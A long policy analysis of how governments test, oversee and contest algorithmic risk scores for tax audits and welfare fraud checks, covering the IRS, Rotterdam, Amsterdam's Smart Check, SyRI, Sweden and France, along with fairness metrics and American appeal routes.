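The random cases are most useful if the agency reserves them for testing. It can still train a model on selected cases if it records each person's chance of selection and gives more weight to cases that were less likely to be selected. This weighting can't correct for the absence of people who had no chance of selection.

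### An oracle and a simple rule

With a random sample, the agency can rank everyone in it by the new model's scores and compare the top of that list with the top of two others. Comparing it with an oracle's list shows how much the model misses. Comparing it with a list made by a simple rule, such as auditing the largest claims first, shows whether the model is worth using. If the simple rule does about as well, the agency should use the rule because it can explain it to the public.

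Some sophisticated models fail this test. In simulations by Black and colleagues, a random forest that predicted errors failed it against the older method. Rotterdam's own evaluation found that its model was only 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random. If that means it was right one and a half times as often, about 32 percent of the people it picked had broken a rule. The model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

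Testing on old audits is easier but less informative. Since March 2021, the IRS has used a model to pick mid-sized corporations for new examiners to audit. Before launch, it tested the model on past audit results instead of running a randomised trial, which its own staff called the highest standard. Such a test can show that the model recognises errors that earlier audits found, but it provides little evidence about errors that the earlier methods missed. For large partnerships, the IRS is taking a more promising approach by reviewing a sample of returns that its model rated as free of risk.

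### Selection rates, wrongful flags and missed errors

The agency should then compare groups using several measures. The first version of Smart Check shows how much the results depend on the measure used. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
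| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Applications that needed investigating but escaped a flag | 56% | 41% |

Among applicants with nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged. But a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake than a flag on a non-Dutch applicant, so the model's defenders and critics could both cite correct figures.

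These conflicts arise because the groups had different recorded error rates. The figures imply that the city's staff judged about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 percent of the Dutch ones to need investigating. The table compares three models that might select returns from two invented groups of 1,000 returns each, with errors on 400 returns in group X and 200 in group Y.

| Model | Group | Returns selected | Selections that are right | Accurate returns wrongly selected | Errors missed |
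|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable | X | 250 | 80% | 8.3% | 50% |
| | Y | 125 | 80% | 3.1% | 50% |
| Equal wrongful flags | X | 230 | 87% | 5% | 50% |
| | Y | 140 | 71% | 5% | 50% |
| Equal selection | X | 180 | 83% | 5% | 62.5% |
| | Y | 180 | 67% | 7.5% | 40% |

Under the first model, selected people are equally likely to have made an error in both groups, but people in X who filed accurately are more than twice as likely to be selected as those in Y. The second model removes that difference, but makes selected people in Y less likely to have made an error. The third selects equal numbers from each group, so it misses more of X's errors and audits more people in Y who filed accurately.

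Alexandra Chouldechova, who also worked on the study by Black and colleagues, showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why no amount of tuning gets around this. If p is the share of a group with errors, r the share of selections that are right and m the share of errors missed, then

wrongful-flag rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r × (1 − m)

For group X under the first model, the wrongful-flag rate is 0.667 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 8.3 percent. If p differs between two groups but r and m are the same, their wrongful-flag rates must differ. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) gives two exceptions, which are when the groups have the same share of inaccurate returns and when the model perfectly separates accurate returns from inaccurate ones. Even a perfect model would select twice as many people from X as from Y.

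Agencies can equalise wrongful-flag rates by using different cutoffs for different groups, but this can mean flagging more innocent people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 percent of one group and 30 percent of another have the outcome that a score predicts. Its solution lowers the second group's cutoff to 0.30, which raises that group's wrongful-flag rate to 26.9 percent, the same as the first group's.

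### Choosing a measure

An agency can choose among these measures by considering what happens to a person who is flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal rates of missed cases for a screening test that only prompts a second look, equal wrongful-flag rates for decisions to detain people, and equal reliability for a score that a doctor interprets.

Wrongful flags should count most in a pre-refund audit, because the taxpayer's refund is held during the audit. Missed errors matter more when a flag only leads to a notice asking someone to check their return. If examiners read the score and decide for themselves, it should be equally reliable across groups. Equal selection rates across groups make sense when the agency distrusts its own records of who made errors, because it can calculate those rates without the records.

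*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal wrongful-flag rates as a measure of fairness. One difficulty is that a group's rate depends on who is in the group. If 200 people with simple, plainly accurate returns joined group X, its wrongful-flag rate under the second model would fall from 5 to 3.75 percent, although nobody already in the group would be less likely to be wrongly flagged.

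Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. That reason is defensible, but non-Dutch applicants were only 1.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged on this measure, compared with 1.7 times when only applicants with nothing wrong were counted. An agency should therefore publish all the measures and say before the test which one will decide the outcome, so that it cannot pick the most flattering one later.

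### How many audits a test needs

A test with too few audits will miss a gap that matters. Suppose the true no-change rate is 30 percent in a smaller group and 25 percent in a larger one, and one-fifth of the audits are of people in the smaller group. The standard error, the typical amount by which chance shifts the measured difference, is for 10,000 audits

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 2,000 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 8,000) = 0.0113, or 1.13 percentage points

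| Audits in the test | Smaller group | Larger group | Standard error | 5-point gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 1.13 points | 4.4 |
| 4,000 | 800 | 3,200 | 1.79 points | 2.8 |
| 200 | 40 | 160 | 8.01 points | 0.6 |

Analysts usually want a difference of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. A test with 10,000 audits would almost always meet that standard here, and one with 4,000 would meet it about four times in five. A pilot with 200 audits would miss the gap nine times in ten, and its managers might honestly report that they had found no significant difference.

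Auditing more people from the smaller group makes a gap easier to detect. If the 4,000 audits were split evenly between the two groups, the gap would be 3.5 standard errors instead of 2.8. The IRS would need an even larger sample to compare races, because it can only estimate each taxpayer's race.

### Inputs that are missing more often for some people

Overall results can hide a problem with one input, so the agency should check each input separately. It can count how often the input is missing or wrong for each group in the random sample, then retrain the model without it and see what changes. An input is a concern if it is missing much more often for one group and its absence raises the score. At the IRS, the obvious candidate is the father's Social Security number, which is missing from some birth records.

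Rotterdam's data had similar flaws. The model recorded each person's language as a number, and many people had the code 0, which the city admitted it did not understand. Those people were over-represented among the high scores. Caseworkers were also less likely to enter comments in fields such as "attitude" for people with poor Dutch, and the missing comments slightly raised the score of one of Lighthouse's test profiles.

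Lighthouse Reports also tested how individual inputs affected scores. Its reporters made two copies of the training data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, and scored both. Women's average scores were about 0.01 higher than men's in the original data, but the gap grew to almost 0.02 when only gender changed, so the women's other characteristics had been offsetting part of the effect. The model was 2.2 times as likely to flag people when the reporters set everyone's Dutch to poor rather than good.

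The city could have found much of this itself. Its code included a script to check whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. Rotterdam says that similar internal checks later found bias, and that it changed the inputs four times before withdrawing the model in 2021 because it could not remove the bias. By then the model had been choosing about 1,000 people a year for investigation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

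### Amsterdam's correction and live trial

A trial should start without consequences for anyone. Amsterdam ran the first version of Smart Check on welfare applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the applications it flagged but did not act on the results. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

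The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do. The caseworkers were biased in the other direction and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without this benchmark, the city could only have compared the model with a hypothetical fair process.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. The method gives each case a weight equal to

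(share of cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated) / (actual share of cases)

If 13.5 percent of a minority group's cases are positive, compared with 10.7 percent of all cases, each positive case from that group counts as 10.7 / 13.5, or 0.79 of a case. Among applications that warranted investigation, Amsterdam gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. It did the reverse for applications that had not needed investigating.

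Most of the gap disappeared on the measure the city had chosen, but the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. So did the difference between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined.

This is a general risk of reweighting. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues tested the method in *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) on 3,000 simulated datasets, with the 13.5 percent minority above and a majority in which 10 percent of cases were positive. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' rates of missed cases. But about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the minority, where the rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 percent. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a test of accuracy alone would not have detected the problem.

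Ionescu and colleagues had medicine in mind, where a missed case harms the patient. In a welfare check, the person missed escapes an investigation and the other group receives more flags. The study's simulated records were also accurate. If past caseworkers had wrongly marked too many people from one group as suspect, reweighting might correct the records instead of distorting them, and Amsterdam had no sure way to know which it would do.

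Amsterdam was confident enough in its model to run a live trial in 2023. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms describes the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic and judging applications better than staff do. Internal tests had found it 20 percent more accurate. The trial covered nearly 1,600 applications and ran from April to July according to the register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse.

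The bias returned in the opposite direction. Smart Check was now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. The city had built it to send fewer people to be investigated, but it sent more than the caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

The model may have flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the people they dealt with. If 7 percent was also the true share, and the training cases were otherwise typical, a person with a score of 0.56 would have about a 9 percent chance of being worth investigating. The cutoff was far too low, and Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have raised it.

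The reporters could not establish why the bias reversed, though chance may have played a part. If the model had wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 men and 12.2 percent of 800 women in the trial, the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors. At 30 and 36.6 percent, the difference would be 2.8 standard errors and much harder to attribute to chance.

It is also unclear whether the trial included a proper comparison. The joint investigation reported that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse's technical account says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would have left the city unable to compare the two. A better design would have assigned applications at random to the model or to a caseworker, then had investigators check flagged and unflagged cases from both without knowing whether the model or a caseworker had screened them.

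Paul de Koning, who managed the trial, wanted about another year to refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the trial in November 2023. Groot Wassink later said it would have been very hard to justify a trial that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Stopping was reasonable, since the model had failed on both fairness and accuracy. But the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own measurements, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times. Caseworkers should have to pass the same fairness and accuracy tests as the model.

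### Testing after release

Testing a model before launch is not enough, because tax law, applicants and the agency's staff all change. The agency has to repeat the group comparisons on new random cases and decide beforehand how much worse the results may get before it retrains or withdraws the model. An agency fails most clearly when it can't tell whether its model works better than the method it replaced.

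In May 2025 TIGTA found that the IRS had tested its models for individual returns, mid-sized corporations and large partnerships before launch, but had no sufficient process for checking whether they outperformed earlier methods or met their goals once in use. These models are separate from the one that scores refundable credits. The division that audits corporations had no specific data on the results of audits its model had selected, and the first 82 partnership audits were still open.

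TIGTA also found that the IRS did not always feed audit results back into its models. The model for individual returns predicts each line from the others and gives a higher risk score to lines far from the prediction. It then recommends three issues to the examiner, who can drop them or add others. When the audit closes, the examiner records the adjustment for each issue, so the IRS has the data to learn which recommendations were useful and what the model missed.

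Timing is part of the reason. The model's last run for tax year 2021 was in February 2023, four months after the first audits of those returns could begin, when few had finished. The IRS therefore can't use the results to correct the model within the same year, but it can use them in later years.

The IRS had also designed these models to learn from all current returns instead of past audits, which protects them from some of the errors that spoiled Rotterdam's training data. Carelessly feeding audit results back into the models would bring those errors in. If examiners mostly audit the returns a model selects, their findings will tend to confirm its choices. The IRS can reduce this risk by using ordinary audit results to check the model's recommendations and random audits to check returns it never recommends. It could also use the old method to choose a small share of audits each year for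 comparison.

The pilot of a second model, which would choose the individual returns to audit, shows why someone has to decide in advance what counts as success. The model brought in more tax per examiner hour but had a higher no-change rate, and IRS managers had not decided whether to use it.

TIGTA recommended that the IRS use audit results to refine its models, combine several models where appropriate, and set up a plan for measuring performance after launch. The IRS agreed to all three. It said it had already combined models where that made sense, and that the other two would depend on staffing and new Treasury guidance on AI. A federal website that tracks inspectors' recommendations lists all three as open.

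## Giving outside bodies the power to inspect and stop a model

The inspector general can recommend that the IRS track how its audit models perform, but cannot order it to. Most others who examine government risk scores face similar limits. Some can see the code and data but cannot change anything, while others can stop a system but rarely get to examine it closely.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do |
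|---|---|---|
| The agency's own reviewers | Everything | Object before launch, if managers listen |
| Inspector general | Nearly everything, including tax returns | Publish findings and recommend changes |
| Legislative auditor, such as GAO | Most of what it asks for | Publish findings, recommend changes, inform lawmakers |
| Data protection authority (in Europe) | Documents, data and premises | Fine the agency or ban the processing |
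| Court | What the parties produce | Strike down a law or forbid a practice |
| Outside researchers | What the agency agrees to share | Publish, within the agency's limits |
| Journalists and campaign groups | What they obtain by request, negotiation or leak | Publish, campaign and sue |

Penalties often come late. In April 2022 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €3.7 million over an unlawful fraud blacklist of more than 270,000 people, which the administration had shut down two years earlier.

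The United States has no national data protection authority, and its courts play little part in audit selection. In Greenberg's Express (1974), the US Tax Court held that it would generally not examine the IRS's motives for issuing a tax bill. Under the Supreme Court's decision in Washington v. Davis (1976), a taxpayer who claims racial discrimination under the Constitution also has to show that it was intentional. Intent is very hard to show for a system with no data on race, so outside scrutiny of the IRS falls mostly to the inspector general and GAO.

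### Recommendations that stay open

GAO made six recommendations in its 2024 report on audits of refundable credits, and the IRS agreed to all of them. In July 2026, GAO still listed all six as open, with no update from the IRS since January 2025.

| What GAO recommended | What the IRS said in January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Calculate the no-change rate with and without default audits | Would do so at a review in June 2025 |
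| Write guidance on using research about fairness when planning audits | Expected to finish in January 2026 |
| Review the data and assumptions behind the selection algorithms | Had set up a process, which could take three to four years from January 2023 |
| Write guidance on checking the Dependent Database for bias between demographic groups | Expected to finish related work by September 2025 |
| Judge the system by more than its no-change rate | Had also reviewed the revenue it protected |
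| Check the reliability of the birth and custody records | Expected to finish by July 2025 |

GAO wants to see documents before it closes a recommendation, so the IRS may have acted on some that are still open, and it says it has done so in two of the six cases. But four of the promised dates have passed. The check on birth and custody records matters most for the racial gap, because missing Social Security numbers for fathers are a likely cause of it.

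TIGTA has had a similar experience with *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024), which came out that November, when the IRS had only interim rules for AI. The inspector general warned that AI could reinforce discriminatory enforcement and that the IRS "must be diligent in its use" to protect taxpayers' rights, The Washington Times (2024) reported. One of the report's two recommendations was to speed up work on the new system for governing AI. A year later, both recommendations were still open.

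Meanwhile, the IRS had loosened its own oversight of AI. Its 2024 policy required a central review of each new use of AI, with stricter review for riskier uses. In March 2025, two months after President Trump revoked the Biden order behind that policy, the IRS suspended the central reviews and left each division to oversee its own AI. It brought them back in February 2026, but only for the riskiest uses. A watchdog that can only make recommendations can do little to prevent such changes in government policy.

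### The list of models

Nobody can inspect a model without knowing that it exists, so federal law requires agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses and publish a version of it every year.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined the IRS's internal inventory of AI uses at the request of two House members. The inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. The IRS could withhold 65 of them from the public because they were sensitive or were exempt research projects. Of the 126 uses, 43 were for tax compliance and fraud detection, and 18 of those were in operation. In most of these, a model produces a risk score or recommendation and an official decides whether to open an audit, but no examiner reviews the Dependent Database's choices.

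Even the internal list left out several tools that criminal investigators used to gather information online. The IRS did not list a system for spotting employees who might misuse its data until more than two and a half years after work on the system began. About 80 percent of the listed uses involved contractors, but the IRS had not searched its existing contracts for other uses of AI. The officials responsible for the contract with ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, did not know that the company used AI.

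GAO also found 62 entries with at least one flaw, such as not stating the system's benefit or whether it was running. One entry covered a model that the IRS had built to help choose returns for research audits. Two other divisions now use it to choose returns that look suspect. GAO thought each of these uses needed its own entry, so that the IRS could weigh the risks for each group of taxpayers. The IRS disagreed because the goals were similar.

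GAO has the better argument. Suppose a model ranks wage earners' returns well, and a second division starts using it for small businesses. Its error rate could be twice as high for them, but an official reading the single entry would see that the model had already passed its tests. Rotterdam's welfare model shows how much a model's results depend on the cases it learned from.

After losing more than three-quarters of its staff and contractors in early 2025, the team that governs AI at the IRS stopped checking the quality of entries on the list. It decided to accept incomplete ones, reasoning that a name and a contact person were better than nothing. An official in the research division told GAO that the IRS might never launch a model for ranking returns, because it might no longer have the staff to do the audits. Others warned that fewer audits would leave too little data to retrain existing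 models, for example after a change in tax law.

GAO made eight recommendations, including a plan for filling the skills gaps and a search of existing contracts, and the IRS accepted all of them. GAO's own work has limits too. It took almost two years, GAO did not verify every entry, and its count of 126 was nine months old when the report came out.

The public sees much less than GAO did. GAO (2026) published details of 57 uses in a companion document. The Treasury's public inventory for the same period lists 129 uses across the department, 61 of them at the IRS, according to FedScoop. The inventory is a welcome step towards transparency, as *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, from the National Taxpayers Union, a taxpayer advocacy group, says. But its entries describe a model's purpose and stage of development, and don't show whom the model selects or how often it is wrong.

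### "High-impact" AI

The main American rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, set minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system can qualify even if a human makes the final decision.

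The IRS (2026) applied the memorandum in a policy issued that February, which presumes that AI is high-impact if it "informs or influences" whether the agency audits a taxpayer or which parts of a return it examines. The table lists the seven safeguards for high-impact AI and illustrates what each could involve for audits of Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) claims.

| Minimum safeguard | What it could involve for EITC audits |
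|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Comparing the model's choices with random research audits |
| Impact assessment | Explaining why the model looks for credit errors, and checking the birth and custody records |
| Monitoring during use | Tracking no-change and default rates each year |
| Staff training | Teaching examiners how often a flag is wrong |
| Human oversight | Naming someone who can halt automatic selection |
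| Remedies or appeals | Giving people a way to contest the outcome |
| Consultation | Asking examiners, claimants and taxpayer clinics about problems |

Neither this list nor the required contents of the impact assessment mentions comparing results by race, sex or income. The assessment must cover the AI's "potential impacts", and this could include such a comparison, but an official can probably write an acceptable assessment without one.

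The policy also leaves several ways for a system to avoid its requirements. Any AI that influences an audit is presumed to be high-impact, but an official can decide that it isn't if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. That would be hard to justify for the Dependent Database, which picks returns without review and leads the IRS to hold back refunds. It would be easier to justify for the model that suggests three issues to an examiner, who can drop them. A team of specialists reviews the official's reasons, and an internal IRS board makes the final decision.

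Another loophole is the definition of AI, which excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. The machine learning model that now scores EITC returns is plainly AI, but the hand-written rules that decide which returns reach it may not be. The policy covers only the parts of a system that use or rely on AI. A reviewer could therefore approve the new model without examining the older rules, even though a flaw in those rules would affect who gets audited just as much.

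OMB exempts pilots that are small, short and certified by a senior official. It adds that people should be able to opt in or out where possible, which makes sense for a chatbot but not for an audit. The IRS usually tests new selection models by auditing real taxpayers. A taxpayer selected by a pilot could therefore have less protection than one selected by an established model.

The IRS can also ask for a waiver if a safeguard would increase risk or seriously obstruct its work. Only the Treasury's chief AI officer can grant one, and must renew it every year. This is a useful check from outside the IRS, but still within the executive branch. Day to day, each bureau assesses the risks of its own AI, according to the *Treasury Compliance Plan*. At the IRS, the official who approves a system's launch is also responsible for its results, and may have an audit plan to fill.

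### After the deadline

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until early April 2026, to document the safeguards. After that, an agency had to stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply, unless it had a waiver. As written, this rule is much stronger than anything GAO or TIGTA can impose.

A TIGTA report published on 28 September 2026 looked at five uses of AI at the IRS and found documents describing the tests for only one, according to Bracken (2026), *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. IRS managers said that they had checked the data in all five cases, but admitted that they had not made written procedures a priority. Five cases are too few to show how common the problem is among hundreds of uses, but the managers' explanation is more informative because it applies to the whole agency.

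Some systems also lacked a full risk assessment. The IRS agreed to complete impact assessments for the high-impact AI it was already using "as of November 2026", about seven months after the deadline. The memorandum required the agency to stop using such systems in the meantime unless they had waivers.

The main weakness of the American arrangement is that the agency itself has to switch the system off. OMB can ask to see its documents, and TIGTA can report that they are missing, but neither can stop the model. Stopping an audit model in spring, when most returns arrive, would leave the IRS without a year's selections, so it has a strong reason to finish the paperwork late instead. A rule that automatically returned the agency to its previous method, or to random selection, if it missed the deadline would make the deadline more credible and give managers a reason to keep their documents in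 order.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 binds governments as well as companies. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential public benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Before using such a system, a public authority must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. National supervisors can demand the system's documentation and, if they need it, the source code. They can also order an agency to withdraw a system that breaks the rules.

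The Act also treats many law enforcement uses of AI as high-risk, but according to its preamble, this does not cover AI that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings. No other high-risk category clearly includes these systems either, so a model that picks ordinary income tax returns for audit will usually fall outside the strictest rules.

The preamble does not exempt tax agencies from the benefits category. If a European tax agency ran something like the EITC and used a model to decide whose credit to refuse, the model could still be high-risk because the credit is a benefit. The agency might reply that its model only chooses whom to check, and that an official decides on the credit afterwards. Courts will probably have to settle whether such a model is high-risk, as they will for fraud scores at welfare agencies. The answer should depend on what happens to people while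 they wait for the decision, because a score that freezes a payment has already reduced the benefit, at least for a time.

The Act came into force in August 2024, and its original text applied most duties for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those duties for benefit systems to December 2027 at the latest. The original text gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance. A welfare score from the 2010s could therefore run for years before it has to meet the Act's full requirements.

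The General Data Protection Regulation already applies to such scores. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and lets data protection authorities inspect a system and ban it. Since February 2025 the AI Act has also prohibited "social scoring", which includes penalising people in one part of life for unrelated behaviour in another. A benefit score that relies on loosely related facts about a person's life could come close to social scoring.

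### How much to publish

Tax agencies keep their selection methods secret because they expect evaders to exploit them. In the 1970s Susan Long, who later co-founded the research centre TRAC, sued the IRS under freedom of information law for data from its random audits, and in 1979 an appeals court ruled largely in her favour. Two years later, Congress allowed the IRS to withhold its standards for selecting returns, and the data behind them, if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement.

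The fear is reasonable for some kinds of information. Suppose the IRS announced that it audits contractors whose expenses exceed 70 percent of their receipts. A contractor who takes in $100,000 and has true expenses of $40,000, but has been claiming $80,000, could cut his claim to $69,000. He would pay tax on another $11,000 but still hide $29,000, and the rule would no longer flag him. An honest contractor with the same receipts and real expenses of $75,000 would still face an audit.

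Other facts don't help evaders. Nobody can add a father to an old birth record to lower an audit score. People can know that the IRS looks for overclaimed credits without knowing how to get away with overclaiming one. The argument for keeping a fact secret therefore depends on whether people can use it to change their score without reporting more accurately.

| What the agency could publish | Value to an evader | Value to a critic |
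|---|---|---|
| The prediction target and the reason for it | Low | High: the target can reverse the racial gap |
| The data sources and how often they are wrong | Low for records that people can't change | High: others can point out errors |
| Audit, no-change and default rates by group | Very low | High: shows who carries the burden |
| The code of retired models | Moderate if the new model is similar | High |
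| Current weights and cutoffs | High | High |

The IRS could publish the first three with little risk. GAO has already described the Dependent Database's data sources and many of its rules in public reports, so withholding results by group seems to protect little. The agency has a stronger case for keeping the weights and cutoffs secret, but someone independent still needs to examine them.

Secure access for researchers is one way to let outsiders inspect a model. The study by Elzayn and colleagues relied on such access and produced better evidence about the racial gap in audits than any official report had, but the researchers could not publish what they learned about the selection system.

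An agency can also withdraw such access at its discretion. The executive order that led to the study has been revoked, and no law requires the IRS to give other researchers access. A more dependable system would give qualified researchers a legal right to apply, with an independent body deciding who qualifies and which details must stay secret. Researchers could then publish unwelcome findings without worrying that the agency would refuse their next request. The EU has created a similar system for data held by the largest online platforms.

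### SyRI

The clearest case of outsiders stopping a government risk score is SyRI (System Risk Indication), a Dutch national system for finding possible fraud in benefits, taxes and labour law. Several public bodies would choose an area and pool their records on its residents, such as work, tax, housing, debt and benefits data. Software replaced names with codes, compared the records with a secret risk model and revealed the identities of people who matched. After a further check, the ministry passed on their names as worth investigating, without telling the people concerned.

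A coalition of civil rights groups, a trade union and two well-known writers sued the state over SyRI. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind the system violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and declared that the law had no binding effect. The court accepted that the state had good reason to fight fraud and could use new technology to do it. But it found that the law did not fairly balance that aim against the intrusion on people's lives, because nobody outside could check how the system worked.

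Secrecy was central to the outcome. The state had refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could adapt their behaviour to it. Without the model, the court could not assess whether SyRI was accurate or discriminatory, and it held this against the state. Discrimination was a serious concern because the authorities had used SyRI in poor neighbourhoods. An American court would probably not do the same with an audit model, because the taxpayer generally has to prove intentional discrimination and Congress has protected the IRS's selection standards from disclosure.

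The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. But Lighthouse Reports found in 2022 that Dutch authorities had kept using a reduced version in some poor neighbourhoods after the judgment. The judgment struck down one legal basis for risk scoring, so the state could look for another. A newer Dutch law, which critics call "Super SyRI", has been in force since 2025 and allows certain partnerships of public bodies to pool data on suspected crime.

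### Sweden and France

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency has used machine learning since 2013 to choose people for fraud checks, including parents who claim benefits for days spent caring for a sick child. Investigators can look into the lives of people with high scores, while others have their claims approved with little trouble. The agency's supervisor, the Social Insurance Inspectorate, concluded in 2018 that the system did not treat people equally. The agency rejected the criticism and kept using the system.

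In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an analysis based on the inspectorate's data, after the agency had refused to share details of the model. They found that the model disproportionately flagged women and people with foreign backgrounds, low incomes or no university degree. Amnesty International called on the agency to stop using it immediately. The supervisor had reached much the same conclusion six years earlier, when it had the power to examine the system but not to forbid it.

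France's family benefits fund has scored households since 2010 to predict which have been overpaid. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a high score makes a check more likely. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, asked for the source code. The fund refused to release the version in use, saying this would help fraudsters, but handed over two older ones. The group's analysis, published in late 2023, showed that having a low income, being unemployed, living in a poor area and working while receiving a disability benefit all raised the score.

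The French score has the same weakness as the IRS's focus on credits. People whose income and circumstances often change have to report more to the fund, so they make more mistakes, many of them honest. A model that predicts overpayments will accurately flag these people for inspection. Publishing the old code let outsiders see this without revealing the current weights, which makes publishing retired models a good compromise between secrecy and scrutiny.

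In October 2024 fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International, asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to end the scoring. They argue that it discriminates and breaches data protection law. Unlike the Swedish inspectorate, the court can order the fund to stop.

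## Notice, appeal and compensation for people wrongly flagged

A risk score can lead to three wrongs. The agency may deny a credit to someone entitled to it. It may spend months auditing someone whose return was accurate. Or its model may send far more audits to one group than that group's errors justify, even if every audit reaches the right answer. An appeal can restore a wrongly denied credit, but someone whose return the agency eventually accepts has no decision to appeal, and even many successful appeals would not change the model.

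Americans have several ways to contest a wrong denial, but very little protection against the other two wrongs.

### Contesting a denied credit in the United States

The warehouse worker in the earlier example has at least five chances to get the $5,700 refund that the IRS is holding while it checks his claim for his daughter.

| Route | Deadline | Who decides | Cost to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the audit letter | Usually 30 days | A mail examiner | None |
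| Appeal within the IRS | Usually 30 days from the report proposing the change | An appeals officer who had no part in the audit | None |
| US Tax Court | 90 days from the notice of deficiency | A judge, if the case doesn't settle | $60, which the court can waive |
| Audit reconsideration | None fixed | The IRS | None |
| Refund claim, then a lawsuit | Generally three years from filing to claim, then two years from a refusal to sue | A federal judge | Court fees and usually a lawyer |

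Replying is the cheapest option, and the IRS will usually give him another 30 days if he asks. If he appeals, a new officer reviews his case and can settle based on the chance that the IRS would lose in court, which examiners cannot do. He needs only a short form if the dispute is over $25,000 or less. Since 2019, people with incomes up to $400,000 have had a right to see their case file before the appeal conference. The file should help him understand why the examiner rejected his documents, but not how the IRS selected him.

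A taxpayer who petitions the Tax Court within 90 days doesn't have to pay the disputed tax first. For disputes of up to $50,000 a year, taxpayers can choose a simplified procedure with relaxed rules of evidence, but neither side can appeal the result. The IRS normally sends the case to its appeals office to try to settle it before trial, so petitioning can also get an experienced person to read the file. In MacNabb's sample of cases that the IRS conceded, more than half of the claimants had their documents accepted only after they petitioned.

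The 90 days start when the IRS mails the notice to the taxpayer's last known address, whether or not the taxpayer opens it. The rule is harsh because about one audit letter in eight never arrives.

If he misses the deadline, he can ask the IRS to reopen the audit. According to the IRS's *Audit reconsideration process for correspondence examination (audits by mail)*, the agency accepts requests from people who never sent the information it wanted, who moved and didn't receive its letters, or who have something new to show. This route suits people who lose by default better than any other, but it is also the weakest in law. The Tax Adviser's *Audit reconsideration* explains that applicants have no right to an independent hearing, must offer new evidence, and must not have paid the extra tax, although the IRS is supposed to suspend collection in the meantime. The 2004 edition of an IRS booklet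 also ruled out reconsideration once a court had made a final decision. The 2004 study that MacNabb cites suggests that reconsideration can work for EITC claimants who find it.

He could also get help from a low-income taxpayer clinic. These clinics represent people in audits, appeals and court for free or for a small fee. They generally take clients with incomes up to 250 percent of the federal poverty line, which was about $53,000 for a household of two in 2025, and disputes of up to $50,000. The clinics are independent of the IRS, though IRS grants pay part of their costs.

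All of these routes require him to act. The IRS does not reopen a default audit on its own to check whether the person was eligible, so the people it wrongs most easily are the least likely to get a correction.

### Audits that end without a change

Suppose the IRS accepts his documents in early November and pays the refund. It owes him interest from the filing deadline in April, which comes to about $220 at 7 percent a year. If he had covered the missing $5,700 with a credit card at 24 percent, he would have paid about $765 in interest. US law allows damages for reckless or unlawful tax collection, but not for a mistaken audit, so he would have to cover the other $545 himself.

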